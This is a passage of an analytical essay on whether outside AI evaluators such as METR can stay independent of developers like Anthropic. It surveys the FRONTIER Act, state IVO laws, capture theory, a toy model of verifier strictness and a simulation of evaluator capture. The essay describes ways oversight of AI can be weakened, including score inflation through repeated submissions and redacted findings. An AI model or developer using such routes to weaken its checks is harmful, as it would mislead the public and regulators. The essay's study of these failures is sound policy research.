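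Researchers could compare METR's earlier reviews with the reports it writes on Anthropic once its staff work inside the company. They could check whether the later reports contain more new evidence, and whether METR also softens its wording or contests fewer redactions. Better access should change the evidence in Anthropic's favor or against it, depending on what the evaluators find, but it gives them no reason to stop contesting redactions.

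## Laws that would license private AI verifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit outside evaluators, and either could let its agreements lapse. Several American lawmakers want to make such checks compulsory, or at least to reward developers that accept them, without creating a large government inspectorate. Under their proposals, the government would set safety outcomes and license private companies and non-profits, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify that developers achieve them. Each developer would hire an IVO, and an IVO that certified unsafe developers could lose its licence.

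### From regulatory markets to model legislation

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argued for a similar arrangement and compared it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

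Supporters expect private verifiers to understand AI better than a government agency would, because verifiers work closer to the technology. Verifiers could also change their tests as models change, while a legislature would have to amend the law. Competition would give each verifier a reason to develop better tests than its rivals. McCarty's work on complex industries supports the argument about expertise, but only if verifiers do not get their knowledge mainly from developers.

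As Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Hadfield and Clark's original proposal would let a private regulator impose penalties on a developer. Fathom's model leaves this out, so an IVO that finds a serious fault can do little except refuse to certify the developer, and it may lose the client by refusing.

Fathom originally presented certification as something developers would choose in return for public trust and clearer legal obligations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

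### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues in July. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to continuously assess its safety work and the risks from models it uses only internally.

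The developer would choose the IVO. The bill does not specify who would pay, but a company normally pays an auditor it retains. The bill does set terms of payment for a separate annual audit, which would also cover somewhat smaller developers. A developer may pay for that audit if the fee does not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

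The annual audit would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. As Schwab explains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a company that promises very little can easily comply. An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework was adequate.

A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would grant and revoke the licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and IVOs would have to report their sources of funding. Later regulations would set the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, so it is uncertain whether METR's free use of developers' models, for example, would count against it.

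The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report faults, though it may also encourage them to report trivial ones to protect themselves.

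The bill would remove several restrictions that evaluators have faced at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records or face fines of up to $1 million a day. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not change what the government reads. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad.

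The safety standard, however, leaves a lot of room for leniency. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. An IVO could therefore help a developer by estimating its model's benefits generously, and it would be very hard to prove the estimate wrong. A pollution auditor in Gujarat, by contrast, had to report a false measurement to help a dirty factory comply.

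A developer would not necessarily have to follow its IVO's recommendations either. The bill would fine developers for offences such as refusing access or failing to report, but not for rejecting advice. Regulations could later make some corrections compulsory. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. When the bill appeared, Fathom (2026) welcomed it but asked for powers to make companies close known gaps earlier.

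In return, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. A developer could gain more from this than it lost by hiring an IVO, especially if a state was about to pass a stricter law.

In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

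### State laws and the European code

Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. AI Frontiers expects developers to choose and pay the verifiers in such schemes. With at most five IVOs, a developer looking for a lenient one would have few to choose from. But the department might also hesitate to remove an IVO, just as governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few exist. Scholl cites the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of whose accountants paid a fine of only $745,000.

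Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* announced, although AI Frontiers states that the bill failed. The confusion may have arisen because the bill changed so much. The version that AI Frontiers describes would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has no such shield. A court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit does not settle the case.

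The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. A state body, the Government Operations Agency, will designate IVOs and write procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance over conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge the agency lacks, but their employers will also get a say in the criteria for the IVOs that assess them.

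Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or employment interest would likely affect their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who worked at the audited company in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. Twelve months is probably too short, judging by the SEC's experience with former auditors.

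Some states have enacted AI safety laws that rely less on outside verification. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Schwab notes that it does not require them to commission an assessment or use a qualified assessor. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, New York and California as states whose laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Virginia has ordered a study of the IVO model.

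In the European Union, companies can choose to sign a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. The code requires independent assessments in certain circumstances, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

### What California's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also asked for advice on whether large developers should have to let IVOs work inside their offices. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Hadfield, and released its report on 18 November.

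The report recommends replacing the voluntary approach with state safety standards, compulsory verification throughout a model's training and use, and a power to shut models down in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that verifiers would have full access to the people and information they needed and that the state would see their findings unredacted. The burden would be on developers to prove that they complied with the rules.

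The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign verifiers to developers, which is meant to protect the verifiers' independence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In October, METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

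A less helpful recommendation is to fund public computing resources with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The surcharge would make a thorough audit more expensive for a company that already has reasons to prefer a quick one. A charge based on a developer's revenue could raise the same money without this effect.

These are only recommendations, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin calculates that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Congress could still override the state, but Wiblin says he has heard in Washington that this is very unlikely before the new Congress meets.

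| | Participation | Choice and payment of the verifier | What the developer gains | Who licenses verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compulsory for the largest developers | Developer chooses, payment unspecified | Relief from some state rules | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | Developer would typically choose and pay | A stronger defence in court | Consumer-protection department |
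| California's SB 813 | Voluntary | Developer can choose and pay | Evidence it can use in court | Government Operations Agency |
| California's November recommendations | Compulsory for large developers | State might assign the verifier | No specific reward | State of California |

### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

Scholl thinks a market in verification would work against safety. If every licensed IVO can issue a valid certificate, a developer has little reason to pay for a stricter one. IVOs would therefore do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. Credit rating agencies had official recognition before 2008 and still gave banks the ratings they wanted.

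Customers might not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because the building could burn down with them inside. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who didn't buy it, so some customers might prefer a model with fewer checks and more features.

AI Frontiers raises the related objection that IVOs depend financially on the developers who select and pay them. The FRONTIER Act could make this dependence unusually strong because so few companies would meet its spending and revenue thresholds. An IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. The bill's verification rules also do not appear to stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with another licensed one.

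In response to such concerns, Fathom says the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work fails in practice. It also supports rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence, and it criticised an OpenAI proposal that would have let developers hire auditors without government licences. These measures would help, but a licensed IVO would still want its client to renew the contract.

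The threat of losing a licence also depends on someone discovering poor work. Suppose a strict IVO keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and a lenient one lets it rise to 3 per cent. The strict IVO has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one still has a 74 per cent chance. A government that waited for disasters would usually learn nothing about either. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to test an IVO's findings before anything went wrong.

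Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk. This weakens the case for letting developers choose their verifiers for those checks. It also weakens Scholl's objection that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their tests. If competition contributes less to compulsory checks, the public loses less by giving it up.

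Compulsory verification can still be superficial. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing models only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in the same article that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Both can be right, since a legal minimum may improve the worst assessments while making the best ones less common.

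### Pooled funding and public assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. A single contribution at the top of that range would be more than three times METR's revenue in 2024. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

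The fund would stop a developer from rewarding or punishing an assessor through fees, but developers would still provide most of the money. If contributions were voluntary, one large company could threaten to leave, and any company could hope that its rivals would pay instead, as Olson's theory predicts. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, but they also suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum help to start it. A compulsory charge would stop companies from leaving, but a developer could still hinder an assessor by restricting access, unless the law guaranteed that access.

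Having a public body assign verifiers would remove the developer's power to choose a lenient one. This remedy has the best evidence, from the combined trial in Gujarat, but auditing a factory chimney takes less specialised knowledge than auditing an AI developer. Wiblin notes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every AI company in depth. Officials might therefore have to assign the same organisation repeatedly or send one that lacks the right skills.

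The officials who make the assignments could come under pressure too. A developer that can't choose its verifier may lobby the body that does, or a governor may want lenient treatment for a large local employer. Random selection from a list of qualified verifiers would be harder to influence than case-by-case decisions.

Verifiers could still compete on accuracy under public assignment if officials gave more work to those whose findings held up when another team re-checked them. This resembles the bonuses in Gujarat, but nobody has tried it with AI, and re-checks would occupy some of the few available experts.

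### A board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit, its standards would need government approval, and it could discipline auditors by revoking their accreditation.

The board would have to understand AI well enough to recognise a poor audit, so it would compete with auditors and developers for staff. Its members might have worked in either group and might share that group's outlook. It would also need access to the developer's evidence, since an audit report alone would not reveal what the auditor had missed. The FRONTIER Act provides this access by requiring IVOs and developers to keep the supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request.

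The bill gives the work of such a board to the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. This official would not need the developers' money but could be vulnerable to political pressure. As a partial safeguard, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. The office could warn Congress about a weak licensing system but could not revoke a licence.

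### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead of hiring IVOs. An insurer that underestimated a risk would have to pay for some of the resulting harm, so it would have reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

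Insurance has encouraged safety inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, and TÜV organisations now certify products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to reward AI developers for good assessments in a similar way, but they expect this to be difficult because an AI disaster could be global. A boiler explosion affects one site, and an insurer that covers many boilers can estimate how often they explode.

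An insurer's interests also differ from the public's when a disaster would cost more than the policy covers. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would halve that chance. It would save the public $500 million a year on average but reduce the insurer's expected payments by only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. Requiring more cover would narrow this gap, but few insurers could pay $100 billion.

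Insurers compete for customers as well. One that charges too little to cover a rare disaster may earn good profits for years, and the managers responsible may have left before the disaster happens. An insurer could also keep what it learns private, because its findings would help competitors and could become evidence against its client. Developers and insurers would then know more about the danger, but the public might not.

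Insurance also covers only harm for which someone can hold the developer legally responsible, so Koivula and Tlaie call for stronger liability laws alongside it. Some insurers may not want the business. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to decide quickly whether policies may exclude AI-related risks.

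## How well capture theory fits AI verifiers

Stigler and Peltzman wrote about regulators that could close a market or fix a price, which AI verifiers cannot do. Some of capture theory's other assumptions fit verifiers better.

| Assumption | Source | AI verifiers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can coerce | Stigler | False for voluntary checks, but a licensing law could make it true |
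| The overseer needs votes and campaign money | Stigler and Peltzman | False, since verifiers need access, money and credibility |
| A few firms face a large, scattered public | Olson | True |
| The firm knows things that the overseer needs to know | Laffont and Tirole | True, and the developer can also refuse access |
| A higher authority can reward the overseer for disclosure | Laffont and Tirole | Mostly false, since donors and readers have only a weak version of this power |
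| Staff may later work for the industry | Research on the revolving door | True, but nobody has measured the effect |

### What developers could gain from verification

Stigler expected industries to want regulation that keeps competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of wanting this. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body, modelled on the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, that would test and approve AI models before release. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

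A body with the power to approve models could protect established developers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines. A long queue for approval would hurt a newcomer most, because a company with only one product earns nothing while it waits. The cost of the checks is a much weaker barrier. If an assessment costs $50 million a year, the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, three years of assessments would cost $150 million. That is 1.5 per cent of the $10 billion a developer must spend over three years before the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules apply to it. Those rules would also favour newcomers by exempting them.

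*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts who did not then work for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought that entry barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, so they had no market to protect. The second reason is now out of date. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

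Another expert thought, like Sunstein, that a large company may welcome a law that makes competitors do what it already does. Anthropic could have this motive, since it already hosts evaluators and has urged other developers to do the same.

Protection from lawsuits is a more plausible benefit than protection from competitors. In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Connecticut and California already give certification or an audit some role in a company's legal defence. Developers could also gain if a federal law replaced stricter state ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than no bill. Amodei answered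 critics by listing decisions that had hurt the company, including its position on SB 53, a California AI law, and its delay of the Mythos model, and Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt it substantially.

Developers can also gain from voluntary verification without any law, because it reassures people. Richard Olney saw this advantage in the railway commission in 1892. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) makes a similar accusation, writing that Anthropic's plan to host METR "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". But a verifier can reassure the public only while people believe it, so a trusted verifier has some bargaining power over the developer.

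### What research on industry influence has found

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence AI policy. Experts mentioned setting the agenda in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. A few discussed private auditors, and one thought auditors might be susceptible to cultural capture because they attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry.

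Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their study that it was. They did not choose the experts at random and asked only about harmful influence. The interviews also took place more than two years before METR first worked inside Anthropic.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against critics. They recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to evade the law. Companies and officials most often justified themselves by saying that regulation stifles innovation.

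Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not measure how far companies have captured AI regulation. They drew 25 of the articles from a set they had collected because the articles concerned capture. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing privacy or copyright laws, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition, breaking a rule counts as capture only if the company also steers how officials write or enforce it.

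None of the 27 mechanisms specifically concerns outside evaluators. The closest are industry groups setting standards without consulting others and companies posing as guardians of safety while doing little to protect it. Both could involve a verifier, but the study gives no evidence on how often they do.

### The groups a verifier has to satisfy

Peltzman's regulator seeks support from rival groups, and a verifier depends on at least four. Developers provide access, donors provide money, governments provide contracts and perhaps licences, and the public provides trust. Peltzman's regulator can make up for support lost from one group by gaining more from another. A verifier often can't, because no donation will buy access to an unreleased model. Developers therefore have more power over a verifier than producers have over Peltzman's regulator.

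However, developers cannot supply public trust, and a report that nobody believes is of little use to them. *ModelTalk* (2026), a ChinaTalk podcast episode, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If only a few verifiers are widely trusted, a developer that wants a credible report cannot easily replace a verifier it finds too strict.

METR also has plenty of money from other sources. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, METR said in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. That is almost nine times what it spent in 2024. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Unlike a paid evaluator, which has to please its customers, METR has to please its donors, who have no obvious reason to want lenient reports.

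Donors can still influence which dangers a verifier studies. METR's listed supporters include general foundations, such as the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but also the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which are known for funding work on catastrophic risks. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that independent evaluation is vulnerable to "industry and ideological capture". They object that current plans for verifiers concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms, such as those from systems that screen job applicants. They argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which risks need independent checks, and that verifiers should only apply them.

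Peltzman's model also implies that an overseer should favour the public more when more people pay attention, which seems to have happened in 2026. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun described how OpenAI's Hugging Face incident turned AI safety into a popular cause, as public anger about data centres merged with safety researchers' concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson took the same side. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

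The timing fits Peltzman's model but does not prove that public attention caused the promises. Sacks offered another explanation in his September post: customers want reliable models, and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to huge claims. Attention may also fade, which could be one reason OpenAI's November agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

### A small model of strictness

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how these pressures might combine. A verifier chooses how strict to be, s. It loses access by being strict, and this loss is a·s²/2, where a measures how much the verifier suffers from losing access. It also gains credibility worth d·b·s, where b is the value of a reputation for strictness and d is the chance that outsiders can tell strict work from lax work.

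The verifier does best when a little more strictness would cost as much in lost access as it gained in credibility:

a·s = d·b, so s = d·b/a

| Situation | a | b | d | Strictness, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outsiders can tell only half the time | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Losing access costs twice as much | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outsiders can tell half the time, but reputation is worth twice as much | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
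| A law halves the cost of losing access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Public attention raises b, but this has no effect if d is zero, because a verifier in this model gains nothing from strictness that nobody can recognise.

The model leaves out the wish of a verifier's staff to do good work. If they value each unit of strictness at m for its own sake, the formula becomes s = (d·b + m)/a. With m at 0.5, the strictness of a verifier whose work outsiders can judge only half the time rises from 0.25 back to 0.5. Even if outsiders could never judge the work, strictness would be 0.25.

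But staff who care about safety may also be more afraid of losing access, because they see it as their best way to prevent harm. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR admitted worrying about discouraging future invitations, a fear of this kind that had nothing to do with income. If this motive doubles a to 4, strictness falls back to 0.25, so a non-profit with dedicated staff won't necessarily be stricter than a commercial firm.

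The model also treats more strictness as better, although a verifier can raise false alarms. It has only one developer, and it leaves out the possibility that this developer picks a lenient verifier. Nobody has measured a, b or d for any actual verifier.

Developers can also influence d by deciding what readers see. In November 2026 METR published a long investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. As Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge whether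 it justified a stronger warning.

### A simulation of evaluator capture

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, studied a different way money can distort an evaluation. They built a simulation with six developers, 51 groups of customers, several kinds of funder, a regulator, the media and an evaluator that publishes test scores. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The developers, funders and regulator follow fixed rules in one version and are controlled by language models in the other.

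To simulate capture, the researchers turned the evaluator into a company that charged fees. A developer could pay to submit several versions of its model in each round and keep the best score. Developers who paid also learned early how new tests would weigh different abilities. A parent company gave some developers extra money to spend on submissions.

Repeated submissions inflate scores even if the evaluator marks each one honestly. If a developer submits ten equally good versions whose scores differ only by chance, the highest score will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. Meta did something similar when it privately tested 27 versions on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

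Dave and colleagues ran the version with language models only twice under these conditions. Both times, the gap between published scores and customers' actual satisfaction was slightly wider than in a matching run without the fees, by 0.010 on average. Developers also put slightly less emphasis on safety. Sales became less concentrated in a few companies, but they became more concentrated in 30 runs of the rule-based version. That rise could easily have been chance. The researchers had also removed the usual delay in reporting scores and made early information very valuable, both of which enlarge the effect. They therefore treat the results as ideas for further research, not as predictions.

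The simulation is weak evidence about whether METR or Apollo would soften a safety report. Its evaluator never chooses to be lenient, because the researchers impose the fee system and the scores rise as a result. It also has no competing evaluators, and its evaluator can't gain or lose a reputation. Leaving out reputation is a serious omission, because Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor's reputation to depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. The simulation does show that an evaluator can mislead the public without judging any result dishonestly, if it lets developers choose which results count.

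### Who controls what an evaluator needs

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish design authority, which is control over what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test requires. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten institutes in three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes.

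In the African projects, evaluators who had authority over design but not infrastructure were at most partly independent. The joint tests had a similar division of labour. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. They count philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own, but free credits from a developer only partly. By this standard, METR controls its money and, within the agreed access, its methods, but not its access to unreleased models. Gyges similarly writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has under the plan for it to work inside the company.

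Twelve projects are too few to establish a general rule, and a shortage of computing power in Africa is a different problem from a developer's displeasure with its evaluator. But the framework explains why generous donations have not made METR fully independent. It also shows how compulsory access, such as the FRONTIER Act would require, could make evaluators more independent, because a developer could no longer cut off an evaluator's access during its contract.

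### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In his September post Sacks also told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". There is much stronger evidence of ties to Anthropic's staff than to its investors.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, in a passage that Gyges quotes. It also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some developers' staff. El Destape reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Kwak described these kinds of relationship in banking, and disclosing them does not remove their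 influence.

The claim about investors is weaker. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, indirectly help fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz says that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving wrote that his organisation did not receive them. Neither organisation is on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. Even if the allegation were true, it would not show that METR's staff had changed a finding to protect the value of those shares.

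METR replies that it takes no company money and discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding helps it meet the financial requirement, but its free tokens and revocable access make the operational one harder to meet.

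Critics also object that METR and Anthropic both have links to effective altruism, but these critics draw opposite conclusions from the links. Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, so a lenient report would seem to confirm his criticism. Sacks believes that Anthropic exaggerates danger to obtain regulation that suits it, so an alarming report would seem to confirm his. Between them, the critics could explain almost any report METR might publish, the same fault Posner found in Stigler's theory. A better test, which nobody has done yet, would compare METR's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of other developers when the evidence is similar.

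METR's work on Anthropic gives some evidence against both criticisms. In October METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low. Its November investigation was more alarming, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz points out that the main finding agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying in public, so METR did not have to contradict Anthropic. But he says the METR team had not expected such a large effect. That suggests the evidence changed their minds, which is hard to explain if shared beliefs had determined the result in advance.

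METR also has not visibly lost access because of its criticism, since both companies gave it access again after it had reported their faults. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, weeks before OpenAI announced its new agreement. This suggests the model's a may be lower than critics fear, at least while the public is paying attention. But OpenAI gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had proposed.

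### Pressure from governments

A verifier that depends less on developers may depend more on governments. METR, for example, has some British and European public funding. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a government that makes a verifier serve its own purposes has not captured it, because the pressure does not come from the industry. Peltzman's model can easily include this case, since a government is another group whose support the verifier needs.

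A government that is quarrelling with a developer in its own country may prefer a harsh report to one that protects the company. Amodei lists a clash with the US Department of War among the stands that have hurt Anthropic. There is no public evidence that any government has tried to change METR's findings.

Licensing would give the American government much more influence over verifiers. The official who granted licences under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether each verifier was independent of the AI industry. One of the president's advisers has already declared that METR is not independent. If the official agreed, METR could not do the compulsory assessments, whatever the quality of its work. The official might be right about METR's ties to Anthropic, or might want to remove a verifier whose warnings were politically inconvenient. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to write the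 criteria for verifiers' work in advance. Clear rules on independence, also written in advance, would make it easier for a court or the public to tell whether the official's decision was politically motivated.
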